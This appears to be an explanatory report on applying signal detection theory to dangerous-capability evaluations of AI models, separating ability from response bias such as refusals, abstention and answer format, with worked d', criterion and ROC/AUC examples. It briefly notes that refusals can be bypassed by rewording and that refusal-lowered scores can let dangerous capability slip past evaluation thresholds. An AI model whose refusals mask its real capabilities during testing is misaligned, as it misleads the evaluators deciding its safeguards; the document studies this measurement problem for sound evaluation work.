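# Separating Ability from Response Bias in Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

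## What a dangerous-capability score is supposed to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and sometimes during development, and use the results to help decide how tightly to guard it. Most of the tests produce a score. A low score often means that the model lacks the ability, and people tend to read it that way, but a model can also score low because it refuses the questions or because its answers come in a form that the grader does not accept.

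Signal detection theory deals with this kind of confusion. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for radar and for experiments on hearing and sight. It splits a judge's performance into two parts. *Discrimination* is how well the judge separates true cases from false ones, regardless of where the judge draws the line between yes and no. *Response bias* is a tendency to favor one response regardless of the evidence. Two radar operators may be equally good at telling aircraft from noise even if one reports every flicker and the other reports almost nothing.

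### How a language model answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

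A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token *i* a raw score zᵢ, and the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*, where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the top-scoring token more likely, and raising T spreads the probability more evenly. Changing T therefore changes how often the model names Canberra, even though its knowledge of Australia stays the same. If the figures above hold at T = 1, the model names Canberra seven times in ten at that setting, more than nine times in ten at T = 0.5, and almost always when T is close to zero.

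A model's raw scores come from its training, which has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad base of information, and post-training as refining the model, partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Developers also teach the model to refuse during post-training. A refusal is a string of tokens that training has made probable after certain kinds of request, and the model can still retain the information from pre-training. Many recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the result depends on how much computation the tester allows. With tools and software for carrying out plans, such a model becomes an agent, which can work on a task for hours.

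### What developers do with the result

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early case for these tests, proposes as a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. Under this assumption, the evaluator does not have to predict who will use the model or how it will behave, and only has to determine what it could do.

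Developers have since written the idea into their policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The commitment takes effect when the developer treats a test result as crossing the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in the policies of nine companies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

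In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. The company released Astra that same week. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the measures this finding triggered, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company and monitoring of everything it does there.

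Verdicts are often less clear than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers took a similar approach in 2025, adding safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker finding than having shown it.

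### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Tests observe only performance, which also depends on the model's tendencies, called propensities in the research literature, to refuse, flatter, take risks, or answer questions it knows nothing about.

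*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. It treats an ability as something of which more is always better, and represents it with a standard model from educational testing. In this model, the chance of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

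A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Someone choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 does best on average with the second option (worth $15, against $10 and $5), which both the timid and the reckless miss. The formula for a tendency therefore multiplies two curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), with a scaling factor. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and less likely on either side. If u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for ability again. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could predict a model's success better from ability and tendency together than from either alone. They also complain that existing tests of tendencies often mix in ability or the effects of refusal training. Tests of ability, in turn, often mix in tendencies.

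What a model can do and what it tends to do both matter for safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured what models *would* do if given dangerous tools, and found that this had little to do with their general capability. It still makes sense for dangerous-capability evaluations to measure ability first, because tendencies are easier to change. Users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rewording a request, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it. A refusal that a determined user can get around is poor evidence that the model is safe, but it can lower a score just as a lack of knowledge does.

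### Four ways to score 50%

Suppose a model takes a quiz of one hundred questions about where and when operas were first performed, and gets fifty right. It may not know the other fifty answers. It may decline to give them because its training has made "I'm not sure" a common reply to questions about obscure dates. The right date may come up in its reasoning with moderate probability, but the model gives a vaguer answer instead. Or it may answer in the wrong format, writing "the Teatro Costanzi, in May 1900" for *Tosca* when the grading program requires "Rome, 14 January 1900". A strict program gives that answer no credit, even though the place and year are right.

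Graders also make such mistakes with fully correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that when a test requires an exact match with an answer key, a model can fail just because the key omits a valid answer.

An experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows how much a model's willingness to answer can change its score. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, a small open model that hardly ever declined a question, and trained it with a reward of one for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. Before the training, it got 49.4% of its answers right on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Afterwards, it declined to answer 27.5% of the questions and got 60.9% of the rest right, or about 44% of the whole set. The trained model therefore scores lower than the original if the tester counts all the questions and higher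 if the tester counts only the attempts, but neither comparison shows that it knows more or less science. Researchers can also adjust this willingness. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

The same pattern appears in the largest models. On factual questions without access to reference material, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score hardly changed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of grading encourages guessing, because marking answers only right or wrong gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

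A model can score low because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. The reason matters little when the questions are about operas. When they are about pathogens, a model that doesn't know the answers is no help to an attacker, while one that refuses could still help an attacker who finds a better prompt.

Evaluators therefore try to rule out the other explanations. One way is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists tools, prompting, supporting software and further training among the methods. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one for several of its biological tests because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores, but even that model occasionally refused. Neither approach is complete, since an evaluator who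 has tried ten prompts cannot know whether an eleventh would have produced a better result.

### Test formats

The explanations weigh differently in different kinds of test. Four formats cover most of what evaluators use.

| Format | What the model sees | What it must return | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | A question | An answer in its own words | Production |
| Long task | A goal, with tools and time | Finished work, such as a plan, a design or a program | Production |
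| Multiple choice | A question and several options | The right option | Recognition |
| True or false | A statement, or a question with one proposed answer | A verdict | Recognition |

A production score measures the quality of answers, plans or designs that the model generates. A recognition score measures how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones when it sees them. Anthropic's biological tests include both kinds: long virology tasks in which the model must design a whole process, and a multiple-choice test on virology questions with images.

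Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define the difference between open and multiple-choice tests. Every question has a set of correct answers, usually a large one because the same point can be phrased in many ways. In an open test, the model gets only the question, and the grader has to decide whether the response belongs to that set. In a multiple-choice test, the model gets the question, one correct answer from the set and some wrong answers, and only has to pick out the correct answer rather than produce one. In one of their examples, DeepSeek v3 chose the correct option but answered wrongly when asked the same question without the options.

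Answer options can also give clues about which one is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options of MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, without seeing the questions. It got 39% right, compared with 25% expected by chance. So part of a recognition score may reflect how the wrong answers were written, rather than knowledge or response bias.

Long tasks do not always yield production scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, since retired by OpenAI, in which the model received five candidate proteins, three-dimensional structures and software tools, and had to predict which candidates would bind to a target. The work was long and technical, but the model was sorting existing designs rather than producing new ones.

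Researchers can get a recognition score without a written verdict. One way is to read the probability that the model gives to the token "True". Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the truth of an answer, from the model's internal activity. Both methods give a graded number instead of a yes or no, which lets researchers do much more with signal detection theory.

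### One detection problem inside another

On a true-or-false test, a model's hit rate is the share of correct statements it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect statements it accepts. Both rates depend on the cut-off (in signal detection theory, the criterion) above which the model's probability of "True" counts as a yes. Suppose that with a cut-off of 0.5 the model accepts 80 of 100 correct statements and 30 of 100 incorrect ones, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it accepts 60 and 10. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The model's ability to tell correct statements from incorrect ones is the same at every point on the curve, and only its readiness to say yes changes.

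The evaluators also face a detection problem, in which they judge the model. The true cases are models that have the dangerous ability, and the false cases are models that lack it. The evidence is the test score, and the cut-off is the score that triggers heavier safeguards. A miss means that a dangerous model is released under light safeguards. A false alarm puts heavy safeguards on a harmless model, and these can block legitimate use. Anthropic, for example, expects the filters on its general-release model to keep blocking some harmless requests. Suppose there are ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones. A trigger at 80% might catch six of the dangerous models and flag one harmless one, while a trigger at 60% might catch nine and flag four. These results are also points on an ROC curve, but this curve describes how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

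Evaluators know far less about this second curve. A test of a model's answers can include thousands of questions and an answer key, but there are only a few dozen leading models and no key showing which of them are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Pooling results across companies is also hard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark differently, and *FUSE* (2026) argues that existing measurements cannot be combined into one profile of a model.

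Response bias can cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability. If a model begins to refuse half the questions, it knows as much as before, but its score drops and may fall below the trigger. Evaluators could lower the trigger to catch that model, but they would also flag some models that lack the knowledge. Measuring discrimination separately from response bias would remove this error but might introduce another, because a model could be excellent at recognizing a workable plan and still be unable to write one. Whether such a model is dangerous depends partly on who is using it and what that person can already do.

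A developer therefore has to decide which score counts as evidence of what a model can do and which score should trigger safeguards. The two scores may differ, because the second depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one with safeguards.

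## Discrimination and criterion in signal detection theory

### From radar to psychology

Sonar operators in the Second World War had to decide whether a faint trace was an enemy submarine or only noise, and either mistake could have serious consequences. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to wartime problems of this kind. In the early 1950s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan combined the engineers' mathematics of noisy signals with statistical hypothesis testing, and began to apply the result to people as well as equipment. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, used it to analyze how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets set out the theory at length in their 1966 textbook, *Signal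 Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

Classical psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, assumed a fixed sensory threshold. On this view, people notice a light above the threshold and miss one below it, and anyone who reports a light when there is none must be guessing. The view also holds that the threshold is a property of the eye or ear, so the observer can't choose where it lies.

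Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a puzzle that this view makes hard to solve. People in experiments seemed to have higher thresholds for swear words than for neutral words. A Freudian explanation was that the mind protects itself from swear words. But participants may have seen them just as well and wanted more evidence before reporting them, because it is embarrassing to report a swear word that wasn't there and people don't expect to see one in a laboratory. Participants' reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

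Signal detection theory drops the fixed threshold. Evidence varies continuously in strength, and the observer chooses how much of it to require. If people instead had only two inner states, "detected" and "not detected", and sometimes answered against the state they were in, their ROC curve would consist of two straight lines, whereas signal detection theory predicts a smooth curve. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines, and found ROC curves bent strongly enough to rule out the threshold models.

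### Building the model

For example, a judge might read statements one at a time and answer "true" or "false" to each. Signal detection theory represents the judge's evidence that a statement is true as a single number, x. True statements produce higher values of x on average, but some false statements seem more convincing than some true ones.

In the standard version, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for false statements and another for true statements. The two curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. If the mean for false statements is set at 0, the mean for true statements is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the means in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and x doesn't help the judge tell true statements from false ones. When d′ is 4, the curves hardly overlap.

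The judge answers "true" whenever x exceeds a cut-off k. The hit rate H is the share of the "true" curve above k, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of the "false" curve above k. The rate of misses (true statements rejected) is 1 − H, and the rate of correct rejections (false statements rejected) is 1 − FA, so H and FA determine all four rates.

To get from these rates back to the curves, let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05. From the false-alarm rate, the cut-off lies at k = −z(FA). From the hit rate, it lies z(H) below the mean for true statements, so k = d′ − z(H). Setting the two equal gives

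d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

The neutral place for the cut-off is halfway between the means, at d′/2, where the curves cross. The criterion c is the distance from that midpoint to the actual cut-off:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A positive c means that the judge leans toward "false", and a negative c means that it leans toward "true". Some writers, such as Landy in *Signal Detection Theory*, measure c from the mean of the lower curve instead, which makes their values larger by d′/2.

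Now compare two judges. Judge A accepts 50% of true statements and 2% of false ones. Judge B accepts 85% and 15.4%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 15.4% |
| Correct answers, if half the statements are true | 74% | 85% |
| z(H) | 0 | 1.04 |
| z(FA) | −2.05 | −1.02 |
| d′ | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| c | +1.03 | 0 |

A and B have the same d′, meaning that the two curves behind A's answers are as far apart as the two behind B's. They differ because A needs about one standard deviation more evidence before it accepts a statement. If A's cut-off were lowered by that much, A would match B's results with no gain in knowledge. Yet B has a clearly higher percentage of correct answers, and subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common way to correct for guessing, widens the gap, giving 48 points for A and about 70 for B.

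### When a biased judge is right

Judge A rejects many statements even though its evidence favors them. Whether this is a fault depends on how common true statements are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let each outcome have a value V, and let P(T|x) and P(F|x) be the probabilities that a statement is true or false given the evidence x. Accepting is the better choice when its expected value is at least as high as that of rejecting:

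V(hit)·P(T|x) + V(false alarm)·P(F|x) ≥ V(miss)·P(T|x) + V(correct rejection)·P(F|x).

Collecting the terms gives a condition on the odds that the statement is true:

P(T|x) / P(F|x) ≥ [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)].

By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before seeing any evidence, P(T)/P(F), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the "true" curve at x divided by the height of the "false" curve. The judge should therefore accept when the likelihood ratio is at least

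β = [P(F) / P(T)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)].

For two normal curves with equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. So the ideal criterion is

c = ln β / d′.

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, base rates and payoffs add up, and each can offset the other.

Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 statements are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Then β is 9, and for a d′ of 2.05 the ideal c is 1.07, almost exactly judge A's. A misses 50 true statements and accepts 18 false ones, for 68 mistakes. B, who has no response bias, misses 15 true statements and accepts about 139 false ones, for about 154 mistakes, more than twice as many as A. A would also be close to ideal if half the statements were true and accepting a false one were eight times as bad as rejecting a true one.

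The base rate and the consequences of errors sometimes favor different cut-offs. A baggage screener rarely meets a bomb, which favors a high cut-off. But missing one is a catastrophe, while a false alarm leads only to a search and an annoyed passenger, which favors a low cut-off. If one bag in ten held a bomb and a miss were nine times as bad as a needless search, the two effects would cancel and the ideal c would be 0.

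Because the formula divides by d′, a judge who discriminates poorly should be *more* biased. If 100 of the 1,000 statements are true, as before, but d′ is only 0.5, the ideal c is 4.4, and the judge should say "false" to practically everything. A judge who always answers "false" may therefore be responding sensibly to weak evidence.

People roughly follow the formula. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) found that observers in experiments with light signals tended toward the behavior that maximizes expected gain. According to Landy, studies since then have usually found that people move the cut-off in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not far enough. They do especially badly when one kind of case is very rare. Juries also seem to respond to stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness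 to convict without changing their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

### Unequal spreads and perfect scores

Calling judges A and B tied assumes that the two curves are equally wide. A single pair of rates cannot test this assumption, because the model can match any two rates exactly by adjusting d′ and the cut-off. Testing it requires rates from the same judge at several cut-offs.

Confidence ratings are an easy way to obtain several pairs of hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (FA). If a judge rates each statement from 1 (surely false) to 5 (surely true), the experimenter can first count only the fives as acceptances, then the fours and fives, and so on. This gives four pairs of rates. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) for these pairs should give a straight line if the curves are normal. Its slope s is the standard deviation of the "false" curve divided by that of the "true" curve,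 so equal widths give a slope of 1.

When the slope differs from 1, there is no single standard deviation to serve as the unit, and the ordinary d′ drifts as the cut-off moves. A common replacement, d_a, divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations (the square root of their average square). In terms of the rates,

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(FA)].

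When s = 1, d_a equals d′. When s = 0.8, the standard deviation of the evidence is 1.25 times as large for true statements as for false ones. In that case d_a is 1.81 for judge A and 2.05 for judge B, so B is now the better judge on the same four percentages.

Slopes like this occurred in the experiment that Kornbrot reanalyzed, which had four participants, each tested in two conditions. In all eight cases the two curves differed in width, with the narrower about 0.79 times as wide as the other on average. The difference in width had little effect in practice, because measures taken at a single cut-off were nearly the same as those taken from the whole curve. However, discrimination appeared lower at very extreme cut-offs, so a single d′ is least reliable for comparisons such as that between a very cautious judge and a balanced one.

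A different problem arises when a judge accepts all the true statements or none of the false ones, because the z of a rate of 0 or 1 is infinite, and so is any d′ calculated from just one such rate. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two corrections. One replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of statements of that kind. The other, called the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of true statements and the number of false ones, whether or not any rate is extreme. The first is more common, but the second seems to distort the result less.

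Correcting a perfect hit or false-alarm rate cannot recover information that the test did not collect. Suppose a judge accepts half the true statements and none of the false ones. The log-linear correction gives a d′ of 2.33 with 50 statements of each kind and 3.09 with 500 of each. The difference comes from the length of the test, so a d′ based on a perfect rate is closer to a lower limit than to a measurement.

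### Forced choice

Another way to deal with a judge's cut-off is to use a test that doesn't need one. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the judge sees one true and one false statement together and must say which is true. The judge would naturally pick the one with more evidence behind it. A cautious judge and a lax one make the same choice, because caution affects both statements equally.

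In the model, the difference between the two amounts of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since it combines the variation of two independent values. The judge is right whenever the difference favors the true statement, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. The model therefore predicts that judges A and B will both be right about 93% of the time, which eliminates the 11-point gap between their scores on the true-or-false test. The same figure is the area under their ROC curve.

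Forced choice removes the preference for "yes" or "no", but the judge may still favor a position. In many experiments the two options appear one after the other, and Landy notes that people often favor one of the two intervals. If judge B picks the second statement unless the first is ahead by at least one standard deviation, it is right 98.5% of the time when the true statement comes second and 77.2% when it comes first. Its overall score drops from 93% to 88%, even though its ability to tell the statements apart hasn't changed.

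Putting the true statement first in half the pairs keeps the position bias from inflating the score. It doesn't restore the five points lost to the bias, but the d′ formula does. If "second" is treated as the "yes" response, the hit rate is 98.5% and the false-alarm rate is 22.8%. These rates give a d′ of 2.9 for the paired test, and dividing by √2 gives back 2.05. Testers who report only the overall percentage leave out the two rates needed for this correction. The same logic applies to more than two options. Guessing gives 1/m correct for m options, and the score reflects discrimination alone only if the judge doesn't favor any position.

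### Discrimination below chance

A third judge, C, accepts 15.4% of true statements and 85% of false ones. It gets about 15% of its answers right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The formulas give a c of 0, which means that C favors neither answer, and a d′ of −2.05. The negative d′ means that C separates true from false exactly as well as judge B but attaches the labels the wrong way round. Anyone who knew this could reverse each of C's answers and get B's results.

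Bias alone can't make a judge score reliably below chance. A judge that answers "false" to everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0%, and one that answers "true" to everything has 100% for both. Either way, it gets half of an evenly mixed test right. In the standard model, moving the cut-off can lower a good judge's accuracy to chance but not below it. If a judge reliably scores below chance, it or something that affects its answers must have information about which statements are true.

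On a short test, a judge can score below chance by luck. A judge who tosses a coin over 20 statements will get seven or fewer right about 13% of the time, but over 200 statements, the chance of getting 70 or fewer right is below one in ten thousand. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to people confusing the responses, such as pressing "yes" when they mean "no". Ashby and Wenger add deception and very poor decision rules as possible causes. The judge might also have learned a common misconception, or the test might consist of true statements chosen because they sound false. A reliably negative d′ shows that the evidence and the answers run in opposite directions, but further tests are needed to find where the reversal happens.

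Unequal spreads create one exception. Suppose the evidence for false statements has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for true statements has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Some true statements then seem far less plausible than almost any false one. A lax judge with its cut-off at −1 accepts 75% of the true statements and 84% of the false ones, which is below chance, even though true statements have more evidence behind them on average. A shortfall of this size at one extreme cut-off can therefore result from a badly placed cut-off alone. Judge C's results are much harder to explain that way, and if C stays below chance at several cut-offs, its ordering is backwards.

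### Objections and replies

The bell curves cannot be observed directly, so their shape is an assumption, and a different shape can change which judge appears to discriminate better. Luce's choice theory, an alternative from 1959, uses the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal but has heavier tails. Its measure of discrimination is ½[ln(H/(1 − H)) − ln(FA/(1 − FA))]. Under equal logistic curves, judge A scores 1.95 on this measure and judge B scores 1.72. The two tie under equal normal curves, and B does better if the "true" curve is wider. Their four percentages cannot show which of these assumptions is correct.

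Kornbrot found that the two shapes fitted the line-length data about equally well. The logistic version was simpler because its curves were, on average, about equally wide (a ratio of 0.99). Kornbrot also recommends measures based on the area under the ROC curve, which don't require a choice of shape. The main defense of d′ is its record. Ashby and Wenger point to thousands of applications in which making a signal stronger mostly changed d′, while changing the rewards mostly changed the cut-off. This is good evidence that d′ and the cut-off are distinct, but it doesn't make small differences in d′ meaningful when the cut-offs are very different.

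A second objection is that evidence rarely comes as one number. A statement can be familiar, fit with other things the judge knows, or come from a trusted source. The standard reply is that an ideal judge can combine any amount of evidence into the likelihood ratio and then needs only one cut-off. Real judges need not do this. With two kinds of evidence, the possible values fill a plane instead of a line, and a judge could divide that plane into "true" and "false" in infinitely many ways.

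General recognition theory, which Ashby and Townsend developed in the 1980s, extends the model to such cases. When one feature varies, the theory distinguishes a change in how another feature appears from a change in the cut-off that the judge applies to it. For instance, familiarity might make a false statement seem more plausible, or it might make the judge demand less plausibility. In a model with a single axis, both may look like the same shift in c. The same difficulty arises in simple perception. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, changes c but not d′, although it alters what people see and not only what they choose to report. A shift in c therefore shows that the answers lean further one way, but does not identify the cause.

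The most radical criticism is of the cut-off itself. *Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) argues that the theory is wrong to assume that bias shifts a person's cut-off. Under the theory, when Judge A's evidence falls just below its cut-off, A answers "false", even though evidence of that strength comes from true statements about eight times as often as from false ones. These should be A's least confident "false" answers, so A should give its least confident "false" much more often for true statements than for false ones.

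In visual experiments where one kind of stimulus was nine times as common as the other, participants strongly favored the common answer. But when they gave that answer with the lowest confidence, the likelihood ratio was about 0.98, meaning the evidence supported the two stimuli almost equally. They seemed to choose whichever answer the evidence favored, despite their overall bias. The ROC curve also changed shape when the bias changed, whereas moving a cut-off should only select different points on the same curve.

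Kornbrot used Balakrishnan's own data to answer the earlier versions of this argument. Measures taken over the whole curve showed that three of the four participants shifted their bias in the direction the base rates or payoffs favored, while the fourth shifted in the opposite direction. Balakrishnan's alternative bias measure stayed near zero throughout, even where the raw answers had plainly changed. These results support separating discrimination from bias in practice, but they don't explain why the least confident answers were so evenly balanced.

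Mueller and Weidemann (2008), in *Decision noise*, tried to explain the violations by supposing that people can't keep a cut-off steady. If the cut-off varies from trial to trial, and the cut-offs for confidence ratings vary even more, the ROC curve changes shape as observed. Balakrishnan and MacDonald reply that the two kinds of noise would have to be in just the right proportion to bring the likelihood ratio to 1, and that the theory doesn't explain why they would be. They also found the same pattern when they used response times instead of confidence ratings. But noise in response times could also produce this pattern, so the result doesn't rule out a movable cut-off.

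An alternative called the drift-diffusion model keeps much of the theory but explains bias differently. Ashby and Wenger describe a judge that samples the evidence repeatedly and keeps a running total. Samples that favor "true" raise the total, samples that favor "false" lower it, and the judge answers when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. A judge biased toward "false" reads every sample fairly but sets the limit for "false" closer to the starting point, so it needs less evidence to answer "false". The model fits the finding that people seldom answer against their evidence, and it predicts how long they take as well as what they answer. If this model is right, judge A's caution would lie in how much evidence it collects before accepting a statement, and c would still be a useful summary of its answers but would not mark a point on any scale inside the judge.

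## The area under the ROC curve as a ranking probability

Calculating d′ requires assuming that the judge's evidence follows bell curves. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require this, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the cases. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared six learning algorithms on six sets of medical data and recommended AUC over accuracy, partly because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common the true cases are. Researchers studying language models now use AUC routinely.

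### Tracing the curve

Suppose a judge scores seven answers by how likely each seems to be right. The three right answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a cut-off above 0.9, the judge accepts nothing, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0. As the cut-off falls, the judge accepts the answers one at a time.

| Cut-off just below | Answer newly accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
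|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | right | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | right | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

Each right answer moves the curve up by a third, and each wrong answer moves it across by a quarter. The curve is therefore a staircase from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. If a judge ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the curve would rise straight to the top before moving across, and the area under it would be 1. A judge that scored at random would have an area of 0.5 on average, and one that ranked the answers backwards would have an area below 0.5.

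Here the curve has four horizontal steps, each 1/4 wide, at heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The heights add up to 3, so the area under the curve is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

### Why the area is a probability

When the curve steps across for a wrong answer, its height is the share of right answers the judge has already accepted, which are those with higher scores. One of the three right answers scores above the wrong answer at 0.7, two score above the one at 0.5, and all three score above the other two wrong answers. The average of these shares over the wrong answers is both the area under the curve and the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one.

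The general proof has to allow for ties. Let R be the score of a random right answer and W the score of a random wrong one. Lowering the cut-off past some value v moves the curve across by P(W = v) and up by P(R = v), so the hit rate rises from P(R > v) to P(R > v) + P(R = v). If right and wrong answers share the score v, the judge can't accept one without the other, and the curve moves diagonally. The strip under that diagonal has an average height of P(R > v) + ½P(R = v), so its area is

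P(W = v) × [P(R > v) + ½P(R = v)].

Adding the strips for all values of v gives

AUC = P(R > W) + ½P(R = W).

This proof does not depend on the shapes of the two distributions. *Empirical AUC*, a chapter of an online textbook on ROC analysis, cuts the area into horizontal slices instead and reaches the same formula. It then checks the result on ratings of 60 healthy and 50 diseased patients, where measuring the area and comparing the pairs both give 0.861.

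When a judge gives only verdicts, all the answers it accepts tie with one another, as do all those it rejects, and the formula reduces to ½(1 + H − FA). This gives 0.74 for judge A, who accepts 50% of true statements and 2% of false ones, and 0.85 for judge B, who accepts 85% and 15.4%. These are the same as their percentages of correct answers on an evenly mixed test, where A's caution made it look worse than B. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers is therefore still affected by response bias. Removing this bias requires graded scores, such as the probability that a model gives to the token "True".

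### The Wilcoxon statistic

Statisticians used this probability in the 1940s to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. Frank Wilcoxon published a version of the test in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published theirs in 1947. The test compares every member of one group with every member of the other. The seven answers, three right and four wrong, form 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The right answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four wrong ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The right answer therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, and 9/12 = 0.75.

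With thousands of answers it is quicker to use ranks. From the lowest score to the highest, the right answers rank 3rd, 5th and 7th, for a rank sum of 15. If they had the three lowest scores, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Each wrong answer that falls below a right one raises that right answer's rank by one, so the excess over 6 counts the pairs in order. This excess is the Mann–Whitney U:

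U = 15 − 6 = 9, and AUC = U/12 = 0.75.

A tie adds half a pair. If the wrong answer at 0.5 had scored 0.6, U would be 8.5 and the AUC 0.71.

*The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (Bamber, 1975) proved that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the ranking probability. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained the result to radiologists. In its main example, one reader rated brain scans of 109 patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Comparing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gave an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because a five-point scale produces many ties, and joining the few points on the ROC curve with straight lines misses some of the area under the smooth curve.

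### How precise a measured AUC is
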